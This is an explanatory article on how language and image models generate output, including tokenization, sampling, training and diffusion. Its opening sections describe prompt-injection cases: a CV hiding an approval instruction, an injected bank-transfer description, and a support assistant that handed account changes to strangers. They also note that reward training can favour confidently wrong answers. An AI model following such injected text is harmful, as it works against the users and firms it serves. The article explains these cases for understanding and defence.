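# How generative AI produces text and images, and the vulnerabilities its output creates in automated systems

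## What a generative model outputs and how that differs from a prediction

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, resembling the material it learned from. Chatbots and image generators are its best-known products. Predictive AI, which is older, returns a label, score or number from a range its developers fixed in advance, such as "spam" or "not spam", a risk score from 0 to 100, or tomorrow's temperature. Both kinds learn statistical patterns from examples, called training data, but they differ in what they output. Other software increasingly puts generated text on web pages, runs it as a program or sends it to a database. Many failures in such systems, with or without an attacker, arise because the text is new content rather than a value from a fixed range.

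A spam filter is a simple example of predictive AI. It is a function f: X → {1, …, K} that assigns each email in the set X of possible emails one of K labels, where K = 2. It usually computes a probability for each label and returns the more likely one. A language model, which is a generative model that writes text, also computes probabilities, but over whole texts instead of a fixed set of labels. For a request x, it defines a distribution p(y | x) over texts y, and the system returns one text from that distribution. An image model does the same with whole pictures.

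A generative model has vastly more possible outputs than a classifier. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has 1,000 possible outputs. A language model writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and any token can stand in any position, the number of possible 100-token answers, each roughly a paragraph long, is 100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500. Nearly all of these are gibberish, to which a decent model gives almost no probability, but even if only one in 10^300 were readable English, 10^200 would remain. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, the number of possible pictures has almost 1.9 million digits.

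A generative model has too many possible outputs for anyone to check them all, and this changes how developers test it. To test a spam filter, a developer runs it on several thousand emails that people have already labelled and counts the mismatches. A request like "write a polite reply to this complaint" has no answer key, because countless replies would do, and one that shares hardly a word with the developer's own attempt may be better. In *Position*, a paper on attacks against machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast narrow classifiers, which can be evaluated by their accuracy on a test set, with language models that produce "free-form and unbounded outputs", where somebody has to judge each result. They add that a model which refuses every request is safe but useless, so testers must also measure usefulness, again without an answer key. Some generated output, such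 as a sum, does have a right answer, but much of what people want from these systems does not.

The number of possible errors also grows. A spam filter can make only two kinds of error: it can junk a real message or let spam through. A classifier with K labels can mistake one label for another in K(K − 1) ways. For K = 1,000 that makes 999,000, which a developer can still lay out in a table to decide which ones matter. A generated reply to a customer may contain the wrong date, a refund rule that the firm never had, another customer's address, a link to a fraudster's page, or ten thousand words where ten would be enough. A language model must avoid certain content in every context, whereas an image classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues consider whether this difference makes the language model developer's job easier, but they doubt it, because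 the same forbidden content can be worded in so many ways that "never" is hard to define, let alone check.

Software also handles generated text differently from a predicted label. With labels, the developer chooses in advance every action that a label can trigger, by writing code such as "if the label is spam, move the message to the junk folder". Generated text can itself be code that other software runs, such as a database query, an operating system command, or a fragment of a web page containing a script. Security engineers call a component that receives output and acts on it a sink. Browsers, databases, command shells and package installers are all sinks. A developer who connects a language model to a sink that executes text can no longer list in advance everything the system might do.

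### Predictive and generative AI in the NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases its taxonomy of attacks on the distinction between predictive and generative AI. According to the document, most industrial applications were still predictive when it came out in March 2025.

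Whether a model is generative or predictive depends more on how it is used than on the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a generative model can do a predictive job, such as rating whether the tone of a text is favourable. But when a developer asks a language model to answer "spam" or "not spam", its output is limited to those two answers only while something enforces the limit, because the request alone does not reduce the 10^500 possible outputs.

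The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to break:

- **Availability:** other people can no longer get timely use of the system.
- **Integrity:** the system works against its purpose and turns out what the attacker wants, as when a shopping assistant recommends a fraudulent product.
- **Privacy:** restricted information gets out. This may be training data, the internals of the model, or documents to which the system has access.
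- **Misuse:** somebody gets past the restrictions that the owner placed on the output.

Misuse is the only one of these headings that Vassilev and colleagues reserve for generative AI. It doesn't apply to a spam filter, which outputs only "spam" or "not spam", neither of which is dangerous as text.

Classifiers have long been vulnerable under the other headings. Rando and colleagues begin their history of the field with a 2004 attack that made a filter classify spam as safe. By 2008 researchers had also shown that an attacker could poison a spam filter by slipping doctored examples into its training data. Altered images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers to take stop signs for speed limit signs. Rando and colleagues call even narrow, clearly defined versions of the problem largely unsolved, such as the standard one in which the attacker may change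 each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps out of 255.

Many of these attacks also apply to generative systems. Vassilev and colleagues give data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) and model extraction (working out a model's internals by sending it queries) as examples. The case for treating generative AI separately is that it is vulnerable to new attacks as well as many of those that affect predictive AI.

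The taxonomy covers only attacks. It deliberately excludes flaws such as inaccuracy when no adversary is involved, which leaves a large gap. For example, it omits a chatbot that invents a refund rule without anyone tampering with it, although the distinction may not matter to the firm that must honour the refund.

NIST kept the division in a later draft outline, from January, which planned separate control overlays (selections of security measures for a given type of system) for predictive and generative AI (NIST, 2026). The overlays may now appear under another name. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), an executive order of September 29 tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project in October without changing documents it had already issued.

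### One channel for instructions and data

The most important addition to the old list is prompt injection, which follows from how developers use language models. They write instructions in ordinary language, known as the system prompt, such as "You are a shop's assistant. Keep answers short. Be polite." The application then adds the customer's message and any documents it looked up. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The model receives the prompt and data as one sequence of tokens.

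Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions arrive through the same channel. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system uses a model to score each CV against the requirements. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, which the model may follow as if it were the recruiter's instruction. Injection is direct when the person using the system types the text, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, page or message from somebody else, in which case the user is often the victim.

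Prompt injection resembles an older flaw, SQL injection. Applications use SQL to query databases, and for years websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command. A visitor who typed SQL into a form field could therefore read or change the database. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar, while David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Their disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because it is about whether the same fix works for both. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the program sets the structure of the command before adding the visitor's input, so the database never treats the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) puts both flaws in one family and explains why this fix doesn't work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code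 from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and inside the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training also teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers do put markers around the untrusted part, or label it as a document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn all tokens into numbers in the same way, whoever wrote them, and have no enforced separation of instructions from data. Even if the proof holds, it does not cover other architectures, and the paper recommends one.

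For now, David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with privileges that someone without them can manipulate into using them on their behalf. Thinking of the model this way, one can roughly estimate the damage from an injection by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model's output can operate.

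### From a request to a sink

A hypothetical mail-order firm shows where each kind of failure can occur. A customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken, can I have my money back?" A predictive system would sort the message into one of perhaps six queues, and at worst it would choose the wrong one. The firm instead uses a generative system that answers customers and can pay refunds.

The application first assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the customer's message, the order record, the refund policy and perhaps a note from the courier. Looking up documents for each request and adding them to the input is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can inject instructions at this step, through the customer's message or any other field that an outsider can fill in. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at an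 online bank in which the tester sent €0.02 with an instruction in the transfer's description line. When the account holder later asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the application included that line in the input, and the assistant could then pass on a fraudulent message. The account comes from the security firm that did the work, and it describes a proof of concept, not a theft. Private data enters at the same step, and anything the application puts into the input may appear in the reply.

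The model then computes probabilities for the next token. Errors can arise at this step without an attacker. A refund rule that resembles those of many other shops may come out as highly probable even though this firm never adopted it. Such plausible but false content is called hallucination. The model may also have stored passages of its training data closely enough to reproduce them, including a stranger's phone number. If somebody poisoned that data, the damage occurred during training, long before the lamp broke.

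Decoding turns the probabilities into text, one token at a time. It often involves chance, so the same complaint may get a refund one day and a refusal the next. The length of the text is not fixed in advance, and each additional token takes more computation, so an overlong answer costs the firm money and keeps other customers waiting.

The model still outputs a single string, from which the firm needs both a reply to display and an order to the payment system. A parser, ordinary code that splits text by fixed rules, separates the two. It fails when the output breaks the expected format. Vassilev and colleagues mention injected instructions that make a model swap letters for look-alike characters, which causes calls to other software to fail. A well-formed order can cost the firm more, because the parser can confirm that the amount is a number but not that the firm owes it.

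The sinks come last. They are the customer's browser, which displays the reply, and the payment system, which sends the money. If the reply contains web page code and the application passes it on unchanged, the browser may run it. Passing generated output to a sink without validating, encoding or confining it is called improper output handling.

In 2026, Meta's support assistant had the power to change the email address on an Instagram account. The Indian Express, in *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026), reported that when strangers asked for such a change, the assistant sent the verification code to the address they had supplied and then offered them a password reset. Meta has since fixed the flaw. The newspaper calls the method prompt injection, which seems a loose fit because, by its account, the intruders needed no hidden instruction. They asked for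 the change, and no step required proof that they owned the account. A web form that changes email addresses would need that check with or without a language model in front of it.

The result of a model's output may also become new input. Suppose the payment system rejects the refund for the lamp and returns a message that quotes the seller's comment on the order. The application adds this message to the input and runs the model again. A language model that runs in such a loop, calling tools and receiving their results as input, is an agent. The seller's comment, also written by an outsider, is now in the same sequence of tokens as the firm's instructions.

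## How a language model produces text

Most language models repeat the same few steps to produce each token. Suppose the mail-order firm's assistant is answering the customer with the broken lamp and has so far written "Your refund will arrive within five".

### From characters to tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression algorithm that researchers adapted for machine translation in 2016. It repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, explains the method with single letters. In the string "abcababc", for example, the most frequent pair is "ab", which occurs three times.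 Replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc", where the most frequent pair is "dc". Replacing that with "e" gives "ede". These two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three and expand the vocabulary from three symbols to five. On a large collection of text, the same procedure turns common words into single tokens and leaves a rare surname or a password in several pieces.

Many tokenizers now start from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so they can encode any string. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. With a larger vocabulary, the same text takes fewer tokens, but the model must compute more scores at each step.

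The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so a given string always yields the same tokens, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) sets out formally. But a model can output different tokens that spell the same string, such as "a" followed by "b" instead of the single token "ab". A filter for a forbidden word should therefore search the finished text rather than the token numbers.

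### From the context to probabilities

The context is all the tokens so far, from the system prompt to the last word of the unfinished reply. A language model is a function that takes the context and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Nearly all current models compute this function with a type of neural network called a transformer.

The transformer first replaces each token number with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mix of information from earlier positions, and a second operation transforms each vector separately. Attention lets the word "lamp", hundreds of tokens back, affect what follows "five". After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix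 to produce the list of logits.

Producing each token takes a lot of arithmetic. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a version of the company's Gemma 4 model with 25.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The model uses 3.8 billion of them to compute each token, and it produced 204 tokens per second on a single high-end graphics processor. Software speeds this up by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, but it can't compute all the tokens of a reply at once, because each depends on the one before.

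Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Suppose that only four tokens could follow "within five":

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
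|---|---|---|---|
| days | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| working | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| business | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| lamps | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

At T = 1, the exponentials of the four logits are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37. They add up to 12.12, so the top token's probability is 7.39 / 12.12, or 0.61. Halving the temperature doubles every logit before the exponential, which widens the gaps between them. At T = 2, the probabilities would be 0.43, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.10. Temperature changes how much more probable the top token is than the others, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

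Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text x with n tokens:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1)) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly. A model that generates each token conditional on all those before it is autoregressive. Generating n tokens takes n passes through the network (*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). For a request x, the distribution over whole replies, p(y | x), is the same product with the request already in the context. The system computes probabilities only for the next token, chooses one, and repeats, so it never computes this distribution for all possible replies.

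### Choosing the next token

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, here "days". This prevents odd choices such as "lamps", but picking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and its most probable continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a pair with probability 0.18, while the pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

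Greedy decoding also tends to produce dull, repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that decoding for maximum probability produced text that was too probable and had a less varied vocabulary than human writing. For open-ended writing, systems therefore usually pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, which is one reason the same request can produce different replies.

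Pure random sampling has the opposite fault of sometimes choosing absurd tokens, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) uses the term "unreliable tail" for these tokens. The risk of choosing one may be small at a single step, but it recurs at every step. If absurd tokens together had a probability of 0.03 throughout a 100-token reply, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. Once an absurd token such as "lamps" is in the reply, the model has to continue from "within five lamps".

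Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2 at temperature 1, "days" rises to 0.73 and "working" to 0.27, and the other two tokens are excluded. Using the same k at every step is a weakness because the number of sensible tokens varies. After "Yours" in a formal letter there may be only one or two, so a k of 50 lets in nonsense. At the start of a story there may be thousands, and the same k excludes most of them.

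Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies from step to step. With a threshold of 0.8 at temperature 1, "days" has a probability of 0.61 and adding "working" brings the total to 0.83, so top-p keeps both. At temperature 0.5, "days" already has 0.84, so top-p keeps only that token and gives the same result as greedy decoding at this step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced the method, found that the set usually held between one and a thousand tokens, and ranked top-p best overall in an evaluation that combined human judgement with statistics of the text. That ranking is based on models from 2019, and later training has changed the distributions considerably.

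*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why cutting off the tail works. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero "true probability", which is its probability in the distribution of real text that the model approximates. Somebody might therefore have written any of the remaining tokens at this point, but the resulting sentence can still be wrong. For example, "within five days" passes all of these filters even if the firm takes 14 days to pay refunds.

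Software can also remove tokens for other reasons before one is chosen. Constrained decoding, for example, blocks any token that would break a required format.

### The loop and its end

Once the decoding procedure has picked "days", the software appends it to the context and runs the model again. The model then processes the token like any other in the context. The standard procedure never goes back to change it, so the model can correct a mistake only by adding text later. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an example in which Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer first and then the reasoning. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then worked through the steps, reached −25, and added a correction.

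The loop normally ends when the procedure picks a special end token, which training has made likely at points where an answer would naturally finish. Operators also set a maximum number of tokens, and the software cuts off any reply that reaches this limit, even in the middle of a sentence or a command.

The software turns the result back into characters by looking up the bytes for each token number and joining them. With a byte-level vocabulary, one token may contain only part of a character, such as the first two bytes of an emoji, so a program that displays text as it arrives has to hold those bytes until it has the rest of the character.

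### Chat roles and tool calls as text

Chat messages and the model's tool calls are part of the same sequence of tokens as instructions and data. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format its gpt-oss models use, describes how this works. Each message starts with a special token and a header giving its author's role, followed by another special token, the content, and a closing token. The roles, from most to least authority when instructions conflict, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Like other markers, these labels do not enforce that order, so the model has to learn it in training.

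The surrounding software assembles this sequence from the separate messages and ends it with the opening of an assistant message, so the most probable continuation is an answer. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns companies hosting the gpt-oss models that formatting this sequence incorrectly can cause cascading generation problems and, at the least, makes tool calls worse.

For the lamp, the model may output an instruction to the payment system. In the harmony format, this begins with a header naming the function to call, followed by a token indicating the data format, the data itself, perhaps {"order": 4821, "amount": 39.90}, and a token marking the end of the call. The data is in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and the model produces its brackets and digits one token after another, just as it produced "days". The payment happens only when ordinary software detects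 the end-of-call token, stops the generation, reads the function name and the data, and runs the function. The software then writes the result into the context as a message with the tool role and starts the model again.

Some of this software is very simple. The *harmony tool parser* documentation for vllm-mlx, a program that runs such models, shows that the parser finds the final answer with a regular expression (a search pattern for text). The pattern matches the tokens that announce a final answer and extracts everything up to the token that ends it. Such a parser checks only form, so it accepts a refund order even if an injected instruction caused it.

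### How training shapes the probabilities

In the first and longest phase of training, software runs the model on existing text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p(next token). With the table's probabilities, the loss would be −ln 0.61, or about 0.5, if the next word were "days", and about 3.5 if it were "lamps". Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over an enormous amount of text, so the probabilities come to reflect which continuations are usual after a given context.

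The loss depends only on the next token in the text, so a false sentence trains the model in the same way as a true one. Models still learn many facts, because on well-covered subjects people write the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. They are less likely to learn facts that are rarely written about, such as a single firm's refund rule.

Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This makes replies more useful and polite and teaches the model to refuse some requests. It also rewards whatever persuades the raters, and a rater who can't check a refund rule may well prefer the reply that states one confidently.

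Another kind of reinforcement learning uses tasks with answers that a program can check. The program compares a number with the known solution or runs generated code against tests. The reward therefore depends on correctness, and this training raises scores. In one training stage, Google DeepMind rewarded DiffusionGemma, an experimental variant of Gemma 4, for helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and also trained it to work faster. According to its technical report, the model's average score on science and programming tests rose by 10 points. As a side effect, its outputs became nearly half as long, which the report contrasts with the longer reasoning that such training often produces.

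The checking program runs only during training. When the finished model answers the customer, it computes logits from the context and its parameters, and no component compares the answer with the firm's actual rule. Training on checkable tasks can make correct answers more probable, even for requests that nobody can check, but it does so by changing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

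### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models generate a stretch of reasoning before their answer, usually out of the user's sight. The mechanism is the same loop. The reasoning tokens go into the context, and the answer then depends on them as well as on the request. For a request x, reasoning r and answer a,

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts and the system samples one of them. The arithmetic problem shows why this helps. A model that works out 7 × 8 = 56 and 56 − 81 = −25 before it has to answer can draw on those lines when it produces the first token of the answer.

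In Google DeepMind's tests, reasoning raised Gemma 4's score from 80.0 to 88.3 per cent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and from 73.7 to 82.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With reasoning, the model also produced about four times as many tokens, an average of 7,207 compared with 1,816. Reasoning gives a model a chance to find mistakes, but the reasoning is itself generated text and can also contain them.

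In OpenAI's harmony format, each assistant message is labeled with one of three channels, which are for reasoning, final answers, and mainly tool calls. The surrounding software uses this label to select what to show the user. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw reasoning to end users. According to the harmony guide, this is because OpenAI did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer, so it may contain harmful content. Developers should normally delete old reasoning from the context after the model gives a final answer, but keep it while the model is still calling tools, because the next step may depend on it.

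### Text diffusion models

Most language models generate text autoregressively, but some use diffusion. A text diffusion model starts with a block of meaningless tokens and improves many of them at once over a series of steps. It usually still contains a transformer. Willison (2025), a software developer, relayed a reader's correction that diffusion replaces autoregression, not the transformer.

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of diffusion language model. In masked diffusion, training software hides a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from almost none to all, and the model learns to fill the gaps. To generate text, the model starts with only gaps, predicts all the missing tokens, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats. The basic version never revises a token it has kept, but later versions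 can turn a kept token back into a gap. Uniform-state diffusion uses random tokens from the vocabulary instead of gaps, so any position can change at any step.

DiffusionGemma belongs to the second type. It starts with 256 random tokens and computes logits for all 256 positions in one pass. The decoding procedure then samples a token for each position and accepts those whose distributions are most concentrated on a few candidates, until their combined uncertainty reaches a limit. It replaces the rest with new random tokens and runs the model again. This repeats until the predictions are confident and unchanged from one step to the next, which takes about 12 steps on average, or until it reaches the limit of 48 steps. The block then becomes a permanent part of the context, and the model starts on the next 256 tokens. On the arithmetic problem that Gemma 4 answered with −1, DiffusionGemma's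 first prediction was also −1, but it changed this to −15 and then to −25 while it filled in the reasoning, so its finished text gave the right answer before the reasoning. The developer chose this example, and it does not show that diffusion models are better at arithmetic.

Choosing many tokens at once can produce combinations that do not fit together. Suppose "one week" and "seven days" are equally likely at two neighbouring positions. The first position is then "one" or "seven" with probability 0.5 each, and the second is "week" or "days" with probability 0.5 each. If the procedure samples the two positions independently, half of the results are "one days" or "seven week". Zoabi, Ringel and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, note that tokens which look reliable in isolation can be incompatible, and propose a way to coordinate the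 choices. Accepting fewer tokens per step also helps, but slows generation.

Speed is the main attraction. DiffusionGemma produced 1,479 tokens per second, while Gemma 4 produced 303 on the same kind of processor, even with a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and verifies them. But DiffusionGemma scored lower on AIME 2026 (69.1 per cent against 88.3) and GPQA Diamond (73.2 against 82.3). Its developers also report occasional stuttering, with the output endlessly repeating a word such as "the". The speed advantage applies mainly to services with few simultaneous users, because above roughly 32 concurrent requests the autoregressive model produces more text in total.

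Diffusion language models are also sold commercially. Inception claimed that its model Mercury 2 generates 1,009 tokens per second, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. Google DeepMind estimated about 600 when it used the model through a public service, where the hardware and the load may have differed. In October 2026 Inception released Mercury 3, and it claims in *Diffusion at Scale* that the model outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 at four to eight times their speed. Those two are fast, cheap models, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer stronger ones. Inception also reported the benchmark results itself, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3*.

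Kuleshov co-founded Inception and so has an interest in the technique, but he and his co-authors concede that nobody has yet trained a text diffusion model with as many parameters, as much data and as much computation as the leading autoregressive models. It is not yet known whether diffusion would match them at that size. Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, which uses diffusion to draw several tokens at once from the distribution of an autoregressive model. Its reported speed-up is at most threefold, far less than DiffusionGemma's, but it is designed to preserve the autoregressive model's quality. An 8-billion-parameter version beat both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark in the paper, which covered tool use, coding and reasoning over long texts.

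## How an image model produces a picture

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel if it is in colour. Even a small colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers (*Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, 2026). An image model has to choose all these numbers so that they fit together and match the request. The best-known method is diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps. DiffusionGemma and other text diffusion models apply this image-generation method to text. Some newer image systems instead generate a picture token by token, as most language models generate a sentence.

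### Learning to remove noise

Diffusion models date from 2015 and were inspired by thermodynamics. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) say they were the first to produce high-quality pictures with them. The method gradually destroys pictures and trains a neural network to reverse the damage.

Destroying pictures takes no learning. Software scales the pixel values of a training picture x_0 from the usual 0 to 255 down to a range of −1 to 1. It then mixes in noise e, a random number for each value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After t steps of this, the noisy picture is

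x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The formula gives the result for any step directly, so the software doesn't have to add the noise one step at a time. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, a_t ends at about 0.00004, which multiplies each original value by about 0.006 and leaves practically nothing but noise.

Take a single pixel value of x_0 = 0.5, which is 191 on the scale from 0 to 255, and suppose the random number is e = 1. At a_t = 0.64, about a fifth of the way through the 1,000 steps, the noisy value is

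x_t = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0

During training, the network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error

‖e − e_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where e_θ is the network's prediction. If it predicts 0.9 for this pixel, the pixel adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the loss. Training repeats this with random pictures, random steps and fresh noise. The target is all the noise added since the clean picture, not only the noise from the latest step, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Rearranging the first formula therefore turns the predicted noise into an estimate of the clean value:

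(1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575

On the scale from 0 to 255 that is 201, so the estimate is about 10 levels too bright.

The network could predict the clean picture instead of the noise, since each can be calculated from the other, but Ho and colleagues got worse results when they tried this early on. They also got better results with the plain squared error than with the weighted version derived from their theory. On a collection of tiny photographs, the plain version lowered FID from 13.51 to 3.17. FID is a score that compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. The plain version gives less weight to pictures with hardly any noise, so training focuses on the harder cases.

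### From pure noise to a picture

To generate a picture, the software fills the grid with random noise and uses the network to predict the noise in it. The software could compute an estimate of the clean picture from this one prediction, but the estimate would be blurry, because a network trained on squared error learns to predict an average, and pure noise is compatible with a huge number of different pictures. The software therefore moves the grid's values only a little way towards the estimate and runs the network again. The new input has slightly less noise and is compatible with fewer pictures, so the next estimate is sharper.

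*Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) writes each step as a weighted mix of the current noisy picture and the current estimate of the clean one, plus a little fresh noise. Suppose the example pixel moves from a_t = 0.64 to 0.81 in one step, a much larger jump than a real 1,000-step sampler makes. The formula then gives

0.47 × 1.0 + 0.52 × 0.575 ≈ 0.77

before the fresh noise. The pixel has moved from 1.0 towards 0.575, and the network will make a new estimate from wherever the pixel lands. The last step adds no noise.

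All the pixels change at every step, so no part of the picture is final until the end, whereas a token in ordinary text generation is final once it is produced. The amount of computation also depends on different factors, the number of steps and the size of the grid, both of which the operator can fix in advance.

### How a prompt steers the picture

To make the picture match a prompt, a text-to-image system uses a separate network, called a text encoder, to convert the prompt into vectors. The denoising network takes in these vectors through cross-attention layers, which give each location in the picture a weighted mix of information from the words of the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) added these layers to diffusion models so that the models could accept text and other inputs. The denoising network trains on captioned pictures, and the loss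 stays the same.

Many pictures made this way match the prompt only loosely. An earlier remedy, from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), used a separate image classifier to push each step towards pictures that the classifier could recognise as the requested thing. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got the same effect without a classifier. They blanked out the description at random during training, for example in 10 or 20 per cent of cases, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with the description and without it. When generating, the software runs the network both ways at every step and combines the results:

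ẽ = (1 + w) · e_θ(x_t, c) − w · e_θ(x_t)

Here c is the prompt and w is the guidance strength. Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.9 for the example pixel with the prompt and 0.7 without it, giving estimates of 0.575 and 0.725 for the clean value. Guidance amplifies this difference. At w = 1 the combined noise is 2 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, and the estimate drops to 0.425. At w = 3 the estimate drops to 0.125.

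*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses another common form of the same formula. It starts from the prediction without the prompt and adds the difference multiplied by a scale s, which equals 1 + w. Setting w to 0 therefore turns off only the extra guidance, whereas setting s to 0 removes the prompt's influence entirely.

Guidance has a price. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures at each strength, using category names such as "malamute" instead of full prompts. Besides FID, they reported the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier can label the pictures confidently. These are their results for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 steps:

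| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improves both scores. With more guidance, each picture becomes easier to recognise, but the set looks less and less like real photographs because the pictures vary too little. This lack of variety worsens FID but has little effect on the Inception score, so a developer who tuned w on the Inception score alone would choose a setting that gives almost the same dog every time. Strongly guided pictures also had oversaturated colours.

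The loss of variety also occurs in larger, widely used models that take text prompts. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) varied the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and found that higher values typically collapse diversity. The paper's method recovers some of that diversity by choosing the starting noise differently. Ho and Salimans had already asked whether the loss is acceptable when the training data underrepresents some groups, since a narrower set of pictures is likely to leave those groups out. Their guidance method also runs the network twice per step, which roughly doubles the computation.

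### Latent diffusion

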